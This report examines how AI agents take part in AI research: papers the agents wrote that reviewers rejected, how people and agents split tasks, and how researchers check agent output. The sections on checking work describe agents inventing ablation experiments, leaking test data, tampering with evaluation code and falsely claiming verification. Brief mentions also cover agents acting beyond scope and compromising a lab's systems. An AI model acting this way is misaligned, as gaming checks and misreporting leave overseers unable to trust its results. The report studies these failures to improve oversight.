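The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question beforehand about likely problems wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

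But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. On the personality paper, the reviewer objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand. The agent also measured a trait by counting words associated with it, so a model trained on cheerful text would score well just for using cheerful words. In the other paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that those signals didn't work, but called the conclusion "a huge leap".

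Both reviewers said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own. The agents then dropped these ideas after quick tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other gave up on six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.

Suppose a quick test on a small dataset has only a 40% chance of showing that a sound idea works. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test will, on average, drop 60% of its sound ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents also began with their most ambitious ideas, so they dropped those first. In the learning-rate experiment, an agent working this way might try the cosine schedule on one tiny model, see no improvement and write a paper arguing that schedules don't matter.

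The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in as many as 15 rounds. The human experts later made many of the same criticisms. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

In a further run of the second project, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on moving between hypotheses, which left little for testing one properly. It found real data in which the relevant changes had occurred, a kind of data the first agent had barely used, but Kirgis and colleagues judged that it still made no new contribution.

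This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They were also coauthors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. The team discloses all this. Bias probably didn't decide the outcome, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

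The lack of a human comparison is a bigger limitation. The original researchers had months, and nobody gave a capable doctoral student the same question and six days. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions anyway. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. This may have led one of them to make its sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

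### When a score can replace judgment

Agents chose well where they could make many attempts and keep the best, because a poor choice wasted only half an hour of computing. The failed projects also had quick feedback from AI reviews, but those reviews listed faults without showing which change would turn a weak project into a good one. The reviews also mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents fixed the faults that were easy to fix.

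People disagree about how much AI development depends on the kind of judgment the agents lacked. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much work at the leading laboratories is open-ended.

Errors in open-ended work are also harder to catch. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study caught the errors because they had already spent months on the same questions. A laboratory that gives an agent a new question will usually have no reviewer with that experience.

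## Which tasks researchers hand over and which they keep

Researchers divided work with agents without waiting for tests of the agents' judgment. The table compares how they divided it across Epoch AI's six phases of research. The company columns draw on what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about themselves, and the last column draws on papers and accounts by the people who ran the projects. The dates show when the evidence first appears, so some arrangements may be older.

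| Phase | Anthropic | OpenAI | Academic and independent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | People, with no clear change since 2025. Staff interviews and the company's own assessment | People, with no clear change during 2026. Usage logs, in which planning is a tiny share, and the company's statement | People. Authors' accounts from 2026 |
| Design | Shared since about August 2025. Claude led 26% of all work a year later. Usage logs, then Claude's ratings | Mostly people. Agents contributed some ideas by autumn 2026. Researchers' recollections | People design the study. Agents have chosen each change in automated searches since March 2026. Public records |
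| Build | Agents, which wrote over 80% of merged code by May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. Code records | Agents, with frequent human help, since at least January 2026. Usage logs | Agents, since early 2026. Authors' statements and public code |
| Run | Agents start runs and diagnose crashes, since 2025. The company's account and single cases | Agents watch runs, and people often help to launch them, as of October 2026. Usage logs | Agents, within time limits that people set, since March 2026. Public records |
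| Analyze | Shared by early 2026. Replays of real sessions | Shared, though people judge which results to pursue, as of September 2026. The company's statement | Shared. Agents read the scores, and people caught faulty images and chose extra tests. Authors' accounts from 2026 |
| Communicate | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence. In November 2026 researchers still trusted their own judgment of scientific writing more | Agents drafted some papers, and people revised and signed them. Disclosure statements from 2026 |

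Researchers had expected roughly this. Those interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), an Epoch AI report, thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas and predicted that automation would focus on coding in the near term.

The evidence is weakest for the phases that people say they have kept, because decisions leave fewer records than code and experiments do.

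### What to do and how to do it

Anthropic studied how people and Claude divided decisions in 400,000 Claude Code sessions, with users from many occupations. A language model listed every meaningful decision in a session, classified it as planning or execution, and credited it to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

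In the learning-rate experiment, the researcher made the planning decisions when she asked for two schedules, three runs of each and a comparison of the losses. The agent made the execution decisions. If it had capped the size of the updates in three of the runs, that would probably count as execution too, because it is a choice about what code to write. But execution decisions can change what an experiment measures, so people who make most of the planning decisions don't necessarily control the result.

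The study also counted the actions Claude took after each instruction, such as reading a file or running a command. A typical session had about four turns, with about ten actions in each. Claude took about eight actions per turn when people kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Experts got more work out of each instruction than novices did: 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words. Most of this difference probably isn't due to expertise itself. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up its five-point scale of expertise added 9% to the number of actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, compared with an unadjusted gap of 140%.

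Between October 2025 and April 2026, sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while operating software (deploying it, running it and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20%. In Epoch AI's terms, people's use of the agent spread from Build into Run, Analyze and Communicate. Monitoring and technical help also grew in OpenAI's logs.

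These figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types instructions. Anthropic excluded automated use, which it calls a substantial share of activity. At a laboratory where tens of thousands of agents run at once, people may make a much smaller share of the decisions. The classification is also approximate. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on the majority of sessions, so they may have disagreed on many.

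### The Berlin survey

Anthropic measured what people did in their sessions. Ververs and colleagues at the Freie Universität Berlin asked developers who *should* do each task, and compared the answers with what early adopters were doing in 2025.

For 2025 they read blog posts, technical write-ups and a recorded coding session by four well-known programmers: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. From these they predicted how the four would have assigned 15 tasks. In August and September 2026 they asked developers online about those tasks and four others. They kept 242 responses, 171 from people who used coding agents at least monthly. The table shows the agent users' answers for eight of the 19 tasks.

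| Task | Only or mainly the person | About equally | Only or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
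| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

Eleven of the 15 predictions held, two were inconclusive, and two were wrong. The wrong ones concerned splitting up the work and choosing which information matters. The four programmers had kept both tasks for themselves, but the 2026 respondents shared them with the agent. Ververs and colleagues attribute the change to agents' better planning and handling of context.

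This is weak evidence of a move towards joint work. The researchers inferred the 2025 baseline from four people's writing, and they recruited the 2026 respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups. Of the respondents who named a country, 63% worked in Germany. German and other respondents gave similar answers, so location probably didn't skew the results much, but the sample may still over-represent people who are enthusiastic about agents. The real change could also be larger than it appears, since the four were unusually advanced users for 2025. *AI Agents for Coding in 2025* summarises a study that observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. These developers also planned the work before any coding began and checked everything the agents produced.

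The survey also asked how people wanted to work on two kinds of task. For a familiar change that was easy to check, 34% of agent users preferred to work through it with the agent, and most of the others preferred to hand it over and inspect the result. For an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements, 78% preferred to work with the agent. As agents take over the easy tasks, working jointly should therefore take up more of the time people spend with them.

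### Why people hand tasks over

Anthropic's interviewees in 2025 handed over work that was easy to verify and needed little explanation. Most of the later cases fit this pattern.

In their own project, Ververs and colleagues had an agent do most of the work of labelling 154 written answers by theme. They relied on it fully for individual cases, even though checking every label would have taken about as long as assigning it. A person defined the themes and read the agent's proposals over eight rounds. Each proposal was 300 to 700 lines long and usually took one to three hours to read, which adds up to between 8 and 24 hours. This was several times faster than labelling by hand, though the group found it exhausting. The agent sometimes marked too much or too little text and tended to add slightly too many labels.

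The group could accept these errors because it wanted to know which themes existed, not how common they were. It acknowledges that the labels wouldn't have been good enough for counting. What matters is the cost of checking compared with the cost of missing a mistake. The simple rule for delegating, *c* < *qh* (prompting and checking time against the chance of accepting the result times the time by hand), leaves out the second cost. Let *e* be the extra chance that a faulty result gets through, compared with doing the task by hand, and *L* the hours lost if it does. Delegating then saves time only if

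*c* + *eL* < *qh*

Suppose a script takes three hours to write by hand, prompting and checking take half an hour, and *q* is 0.8. The right-hand side is then 2.4 hours. An extra 5% chance of an undetected error hardly matters if the error would waste two hours, because the left-hand side is only 0.6 hours. If colleagues would spend 100 hours building on the wrong result, the left-hand side is 5.5 hours, and the researcher should write the script herself or check it much more carefully.

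Researchers also tend to hand over tasks that have a clear test of success. Willison quotes Lalit Maganti, who lost weeks early in a software project following AI "down dead ends" on its architecture. Maganti says this happened because design has no such test, whereas code either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. But the Berlin respondents were most willing to hand over throwaway prototypes, which don't have a test either. A developer can look at three prototypes, keep one and delete the others, so a bad one wastes little time. Maganti's design work felt productive, and he found out that it had failed only after weeks.

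Claude diagnosed the crash of training jobs at Anthropic even though the engineer had explained very little, because it could find the missing context by experimenting on the cluster. By the standards of 2025, a person should have kept a task with so little context. Lack of context is a serious obstacle only when the agent has nowhere to find the information, such as the reason a team gave up on a similar experiment last year.

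Anthropic chose this example because it went well, and one case doesn't show how often an agent with access to a live cluster makes things worse. But staff at OpenAI also report that agents are very good at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure, which outsiders know nothing about, so the rule about context seems weaker than it was in 2025.

### What people keep

People at both laboratories keep decisions about large amounts of computing power. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. On August 7, 2026, for example, the company restricted where its Astra model could run, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, and this shift accounted for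 about 85% of the decline.

Yet agents do much of the work around expensive runs. At OpenAI, they succeed without help far more often at monitoring runs than at launching them. Monitoring a run doesn't commit any new computing power, and an agent can notice a fault overnight. Because runs are expensive, people decide for themselves whether to launch them, but they may hand over the work that follows.

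When others will build on the work, people more often keep the job of approving it than the job of doing it. Most of the Berlin respondents kept the final decision on whether a change was ready to ship. At Anthropic, agents write most of the code that the whole company depends on, and in the CT project the agent wrote even the scanner geometry, though under close supervision.

Researchers also keep decisions they disagree about. In the survey, 90% of agent users said people should decide what counts as acceptable use of AI, more than for any other task. Experts also disagree about which research directions to choose, as the safety researchers did over proposals. When experts disagree that much, it is hard to check an agent's choice or train it to choose better.

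First drafts of papers are an exception. The Microsoft researchers and Schmalbach both had an agent write the first draft, even though coauthors often disagree about how strongly to state a finding. Researchers aren't committed to a draft's claims until they submit it.

### Inability, enjoyment and accountability

Researchers have at least three reasons to keep a task: agents do it badly, they enjoy it, or someone must answer for the result. Tasks kept because agents do them badly should move to agents as they improve. People could keep decisions they are accountable for even if agents became better at making them.

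Much of the work that researchers kept for themselves in 2025 seems to be shifting to agents. Interviewees at Anthropic said they held on to design, but by August 2026 Claude was choosing the method in about a quarter of the company's research and development. Some of OpenAI's pre-training researchers now credit Codex with useful ideas. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, though this is only a forecast.

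People seem to keep few tasks just because they enjoy them. Only 14 of the 154 written answers in the Berlin survey gave a personal preference without a practical reason. One developer saw software as a craft and wondered what value there was in "only defining some tasks". Another had written code for almost 30 years and never wanted to write another line. The count is uncertain because the group had to tighten its labels after finding too many answers of this kind, and because people may describe a preference as a practical reason to sound more professional.

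Respondents to Anthropic's 2025 survey similarly estimated that more than half of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have minded doing themselves. Some also unintentionally lost things they valued. One Anthropic employee described asking colleagues for small favours as a "gift economy", and said that each request that now goes to Claude is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

Accountability has changed least. The four programmers of 2025 all considered themselves responsible for whatever their agents produced, and a year later almost everyone surveyed, including people who didn't use agents, agreed that developers should answer for an agent's mistakes. Agent users and non-users ranked tasks in nearly the same order, from those that belong most to people to those that belong most to agents. They differed mainly in how many of those tasks they would delegate. For writing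 code and checking it with tests, 66% of users chose the agent, compared with 21% of non-users.

Researchers are therefore still handing over more tasks, mostly in an order that researchers had already described in 2024, and this will probably continue for a while. In the Berlin survey, 68% of agent users said they let the tools do more work as they gained experience, and 36% said they trusted the tools more than themselves for many tasks. Experience may not be the whole cause, because people who trust agents are more likely to use them heavily in the first place.

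A person can be accountable for work they don't understand. One Berlin respondent remained responsible for the agent's code but found reading it so boring and repetitive that they "just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

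## How researchers check what agents produce

A person who accepts the result of an agent's experiment is trusting the specification, the code, the run, the numbers and the interpretation. It makes sense to check them in that order, because checking a later step often won't reveal a mistake in an earlier one. For instance, if a program trains a model on the test questions, running it again will produce the same inflated score. The table applies this sequence to the learning-rate experiment.

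| Stage | How the experiment could go wrong | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody tuned the constant rate, so the cosine schedule beats a weak opponent | Give both schedules the same number of tuning runs |
| Code | Some of the test text is also in the training files | Search the training files for passages from the test text |
| Run | The agent caps the updates in the three runs that it restarts | Compare the saved settings and code of all six runs |
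| Numbers | The summary sets the best cosine run (2.29) against the average constant run (2.34) | Recalculate both averages from the logs |
| Interpretation | The agent concludes that cosine schedules help language models in general | Compare the gap of 0.013 with the spread between identical runs |

Many of the documented failures come from systems that carry out whole projects by themselves. These systems probably make more mistakes than an agent working alongside a researcher, but some of their developers reviewed the records and published their findings.

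### Specification: an unfair comparison

*Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) tested which kind of error message best helps an agent correct a faulty request. In an early version of the experiment, long messages in plain English did about as well as the structured messages that the researchers favored, which would have reversed the paper's main conclusion. When the researchers traced this unexpected result, they found that the plain-English messages contained the answers, such as the exact brand or amount that the agent needed. They then wrote a script that, before each evaluation, searches everything the model can read for known answers.

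Researchers made mistakes like this before coding agents existed. Delegation makes them harder to notice, because a researcher who asks an agent for "a control condition" may never read the messages the control group received.

Agents can also compare a new method with too few others. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published machine-learning paper and its code, looks for an improvement and writes a new paper. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did the programming. The system compared each new method only with the method it set out to improve. AI reviewers at Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI, objected to this, and Miyai and colleagues agreed. They think a person still has to choose the methods to compare against and make sure the agent reproduces them accurately.

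The system also tried up to 50 improvements and stopped when one beat the original method, which made chance successes more likely. If a worthless change had a 5% chance of winning by luck, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one winner 92% of the time. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the successes may have been chance. A researcher can check by rerunning the winner and the original on data that was not used in the search.

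### Code: test information reaching the model

One of the published methods that Miyai and colleagues used decides whether an image belongs to a category the model knows. The standard evaluation program processes familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The agent often added a step that adjusted each image's values using statistics for its whole batch. Because each batch contained only one kind of image, those statistics revealed which kind it was. This raised the score without making the method better at judging individual images.

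This step looks routine in a list of code changes. Only someone who knows how the evaluation program fills its batches would see the fault, and the agent hadn't changed that program. Miyai and colleagues say that an expert would recognize the fault immediately. A less experienced researcher could rerun the test with familiar and unfamiliar images mixed in every batch, and if the gain disappeared, it came from how the batches had been filled.

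The three papers the group studied closely contained no methods that leaked test data. But the group had chosen them from 18 after reading the code and results, so they are weak evidence of how often the system makes such mistakes. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites research in which agents tampered with evaluation code or leaked held-out data when they had the opportunity.

Software can do some of the searching. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that records its work and has separate "audit agents" that answer questions about the record. The system's developers used these agents to prevent test data leaks and detect prohibited downloads.

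### Run: experiments that never happened

An ablation study removes parts of a method one at a time to see which of them matter. When an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablations, the writing agent in Miyai and colleagues' system often invented some, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent results wasn't enough; it also needed a structured summary of every experiment actually run. Even then, some papers described side experiments that nobody had run, in the ablations and analyses, which readers are less likely to check than the main results.

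Researchers can check an agent's claims by asking for the saved output behind each one, and software can enforce this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that one agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks when it had verified none. Its claims matched what it had verified only when the surrounding software required verification.

Repeating the experiment is a stronger check, and agents can now do much of that work. Anthropic reports that AI systems reproduced about 20% of published results on the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 and reached roughly the highest possible score fifteen months later. But the benchmark supplies the original code and data, so a successful repeat shows that the program gives the reported number, while the program itself may still be flawed. Repeating a large training run also takes as much computing power as the original run.

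### Numbers: the wrong run, or the wrong reason

*Beyond fabrication* distinguishes numbers that an agent made up from real numbers that it reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the logs for a number catches the first kind of error but not the second. In the learning-rate table above, 2.29 is a real result, so a search would find it. To catch the error, someone has to trace the number to its run and check whether that run supports the comparison. Miyai and colleagues considerably reduced copying errors by having software, instead of the writing agent, turn the results into tables.

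A correct number can also fail to measure what the researcher cares about. In the weak-to-strong project, one agent scored well on mathematics by ignoring the weak teacher. A researcher could detect this by scrambling the teacher's labels. A method that learned from the teacher would then do much worse, while the agent's method would do as well as before.

### Interpretation: more than the data support

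Miyai and colleagues found papers that reported patterns their own figures didn't show. When a method did well, the writing agent also tended to give a plausible but unsupported explanation. A simple defence is to look at the figure before reading the agent's description, and decide in advance what result would count against the idea.

AI reviewers that see only the paper are little help here. For one of the published methods, an AI reviewer gave two of the system's papers 6.25 and 6.5, and gave the paper that the researchers selected a 6. The two higher-scoring papers contained more false numbers and claims than the selected one.

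An agent's claim to have checked its own work may also mean very little. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested agents on open research problems, describes one that said a "third independent verification pass" had confirmed its paper. The output just before that message showed a search for typesetting errors, undefined citations and leftover placeholders.

### How developers organise their supervision

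In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers with 3 to 26 years of experience use their own agents on their own projects. Four were graduate students, one of whom was making figures for a research paper, and a fifth was a machine-learning engineer. In a 90-minute video call, each developer gave a short interview, worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents.

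The group started from an older account by Sheridan of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. From the diagrams and recordings, the group produced seven stages for coding agents:

- Plan: set the goal, the limits and the test of success, often over several drafts. The plan is also the agent's first instruction, so there is no separate teaching step at the start.
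- Monitor: read the agent's reasoning and output as it works.
- Wait: leave it running and do something else, such as starting another agent or watching YouTube.
- Review: compare the finished work with what the person wanted.
- Teach: send the agent back with corrections.
- Manual Fix: make the correction by hand when that is quicker.
- Update Assets: save a lesson in a file or tool that the agent will use next time. This stage is optional.

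Developers repeat the loop from Review through Teach or Manual Fix until they are satisfied. If they notice a serious problem while monitoring, they stop the agent and return to Plan.

Park and colleagues then studied 102 Reddit discussions about coding agents. In the 30 that they analysed first, about a third of the relevant quotations concerned Review and 7% concerned Monitor. These shares reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Many developers put more effort into planning so that they could check less later. One recommended defining "done" in a single line beforehand, such as "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". Others had models from different companies review each other's work, or set up programs that run a test after each edit. A researcher could set up a similar program to compare the settings of all six learning-rate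 runs whenever the agent changes one.

The study didn't measure whether any of these habits reduce errors. Participants also had to bring a task with a clear goal that would fit into 40 minutes, which excludes most research. When an experiment runs overnight, the researcher spends far more of the time waiting and has to catch whatever went wrong in the meantime during Review.

### Approving what agents do

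Reviewers usually focus on the finished code, but some of an agent's actions don't show up in it. An agent could download a copy of a dataset that includes the test answers, or delete the logs of a failed run. Many coding agents ask for permission before such actions.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about approving agents' actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers were most likely to do this with access to the internet and outside services, which 36% often approved without close review. Only 20% kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

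Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents. Developers who read the list of code changes were more careful about several risky kinds of action.

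Quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, harmless command, and the survey didn't ask whether people had allowed some actions in advance. The answers are also self-reported, mostly by software developers rather than researchers. Still, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They stepped in mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Those are also the problems most likely to spoil an experiment. AI laboratories tightened their agents' permissions in 2026 after agents acted outside their assigned scope.

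### When review becomes the bottleneck

Careful review takes time, and agents produce more to review. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need a full working day to read eight times as much with the same care. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. The company studied by He and colleagues had stable merge and revert rates, but these are only weak evidence that lighter review is enough.

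Anthropic responded by adding an automated reviewer. A version of Claude now checks each proposed change to the company's code for bugs, security flaws and other defects before anyone can merge it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on its own history and found the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot website.

This is a good result, because those bugs had already got past some very capable engineers. But Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, and engineers who see too many will start to ignore its warnings. The test also covered mistakes that Anthropic attributes to its engineers, whereas Claude now writes most of the company's code and may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself. Two reviewers who each catch half of all bugs would together miss a quarter of them if their misses were unrelated,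 but half if they missed the same ones.

The figure of a third also may not apply to experiments. Anthropic had a list of known bugs from past incidents to test against, but faulty experiments rarely produce such a list. DiscoveryAgent's developers planted errors instead. They took 50 claims from each of three research systems, inflated 25 of them, and tested whether an audit agent could identify the inflated claims using each system's records. A laboratory could do the same with its own experiments to measure how much its reviewers miss.

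### Whether people understand what they approve

Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes approved code that they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) measured how much understanding people lose when an agent writes the code. They gave 54 computer-science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Some students had an agent that edited their code, while others had to write the program themselves with help from a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

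The agent group finished faster and made more accurate games. The students then answered questions about their own programs while seeing only short extracts from them.

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

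Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so the agent group barely recognized its own programs. Those programs were also longer (125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83), so the students had more to remember. The lower score on what the code was for is more worrying, because people who don't know what code is for can't tell whether it works as intended.

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, because the agent group started from better code but understood it less. Students who reviewed the agent's changes file by file scored higher on the questions than those who accepted everything automatically (78% compared with 62%). But only a few students worked in either way, and the file-by-file reviewers had also done better on a programming quiz beforehand.

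Experts would probably show an effect in the same direction, since anyone is likely to remember less about code they didn't write, but the effect may be smaller. In both groups, students with stronger programming knowledge understood their code better, and experts usually know their own projects far better than these students knew a new game. Experts also have more reason to check, while the students didn't know that a quiz was coming and would lose nothing if the game had a bug. The experiment measured how well people understood one program after less than an hour, so it can't settle the long-term concern behind the paradox of supervision.

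The students' results are most relevant to experts working outside their field, as Anthropic's data scientists were when Claude wrote their web applications. A machine-learning researcher may also need to predict how an experiment will behave more than to remember the code. The two groups did equally well only on the questions closest to that skill, which asked what would happen if the code changed. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy.

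## How cheap experiments change what researchers choose to study

When an agent can write and run an experiment with little help, the main remaining limits are computing power and the researcher's attention. According to Anthropic, producing a result now takes almost no human time, though it still uses computing power, so the question becomes "Which of these experiments is worth running?" Researchers could use the time they save to test their existing questions more thoroughly or to study questions they would previously have skipped.

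### Work that nobody would have done

In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was something "no one would have done" without it. This is the best-known sign that people try more with an agent. Since staff used Claude in 59% of their work, that 27% amounts to about 16% of everything they did, or a little under one day a week. Respondents chose from ranges 20 points wide, so the true share of their Claude work could be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

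Much of this extra work has little to do with choosing research directions. Anthropic lists documentation, tests, interactive dashboards, scaled-up projects, and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. Only the exploratory work is likely to lead a group to a new question, and Anthropic didn't publish how much of the 27% was exploratory. One researcher who ran many copies of Claude on different approaches to the same problem compared them to horses, saying that "having a million horses… allows you to test a bunch of different ideas".

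The Pre-training team's heavy use of Claude for extra experiments is more relevant but ambiguous, because "extra experiments" covers both running a known comparison with ten more random seeds and testing ten new network designs.

OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Codex use became more widespread over the same period, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly, and the count can't be used to separate the two causes. It also doesn't measure how large the experiments were. Fortune interprets OpenAI's spending figures as a sign that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly, so a minority may account for much of the rise.

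OpenAI uses the same figures to argue to investors and customers that more work becomes worth doing as models improve. Companies that sell AI have a commercial reason to say this. But Anthropic also reports the drawback that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

### When OpenAI restricted Astra

One kind of experiment at OpenAI became harder to run in August 2026. The company had tightened security on its research systems on July 20, after learning that its agents had compromised them, and computing for reinforcement learning had fallen sharply. On August 7, it also confined Astra to more secure environments.

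In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, GPUs for Astra-class models fell 59.2% over the week after the restrictions, and a 17.2% rise in GPUs for other models made up for about 85% of that fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the GPUs fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total number of GPUs shrank by about 2%.

The GPUs were in use for other work within a week, so researchers probably already had experiments waiting. This fits Anthropic's account of having more ideas than it can pursue. When experiments are already waiting, an extra one usually takes computing power from another, unless the company buys more GPUs or makes each experiment smaller.

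Researchers moved to what they could run, but they may not have changed what they studied. Someone testing a training method on Astra could have tested the same method on an older model. OpenAI's evidence that people found other uses for the GPUs is anecdotal. Most of the Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures, so part of the fall may reflect the end of those tests. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers substituting other models.

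### Which ideas become worth trying

Suppose a success on some question would be worth 100 hours of a researcher's time. Testing one idea takes eight hours of her work, plus computing power that costs as much as two more hours. The total is equivalent to ten hours of her time, so the test is worth running only if the idea has at least a 10% chance of success. If an agent cuts her work to one hour, the total falls to three hours, and a 3% chance is enough.

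Suppose another question needs computing power worth 200 hours. The agent cuts the total for a test from 208 hours to 201, so it hardly changes which ideas are worth trying. The small test used to need about a twentieth of the resources of the large one, and now it needs less than a sixtieth. Agents therefore make long shots worth trying mainly where experiments are small, and they make large experiments look more demanding by comparison.

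Some evidence supports the optimistic half of this argument. A senior engineer at Anthropic said that agents made junior colleagues "more bold with the types of projects they will take on". In the weak-to-strong project, agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so ideas that experts would reject can be worth trying.

The worry is that researchers will drift towards questions whose answers can be scored quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy wrote that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute, such as training a smaller network. He suggested that people consider whether their own problem is of this kind. Many important problems aren't, because testing them takes a lot of compute or time. Finding out whether a safety method still works on a much larger model takes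 a large run, and finding out how people's habits change after a year with an AI assistant takes a year.

Even when a problem has a quick score, the score can leave out what matters. In the CT project, for example, the noise-free score didn't show how badly the best solver coped with noise.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) describes a way to keep the speed of automated research without relying on the score to identify discoveries. It compares automated research to fuzz testing, in which software feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs. The software prioritizes inputs that make the program run new parts of its code, but running new code doesn't prove that a bug exists. Similarly, a score that is quick to compute could guide an agent's search, while a separate test that the agent can't optimize would determine what counts as a discovery. People would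 choose the problem at the start and judge the result at the end.

This proposal depends on the low-compute score predicting the protected test, which the position paper leaves as an open question. The evidence from earlier projects is mixed. The noise-free CT ranking was almost no help in predicting the noisy one. But when Chen and colleagues scored agents on several benchmarks at once, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw.

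Agents may also help with slow questions, because researchers who spend less time on code have more time for them. There is no good evidence on whether machine-learning groups now spend more or less of their time on such questions.

### False positives

Ideas that become worth trying at a 3% chance of success are less likely to work than those researchers tried before. This affects how much researchers can trust a positive result.

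Suppose that each test detects 80% of the ideas that really work (its power) and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. If an idea has a chance *c* of being right and the test has power *p*, the share of positive results that are true is

*cp* / (*cp* + 0.05(1 − *c*))

If a researcher tests ten ideas that each have a 10% chance of being right, one is right on average. The tests produce an average of 0.8 true positives and 0.45 false positives, so about 64% of the positive results are true. The table compares this with three ways of testing a hundred ideas.

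| Ideas tested | Chance each is right | Power | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 80% | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 100 | 2% | 80% | 1.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% | 0.4 | 4.9 | 8% |

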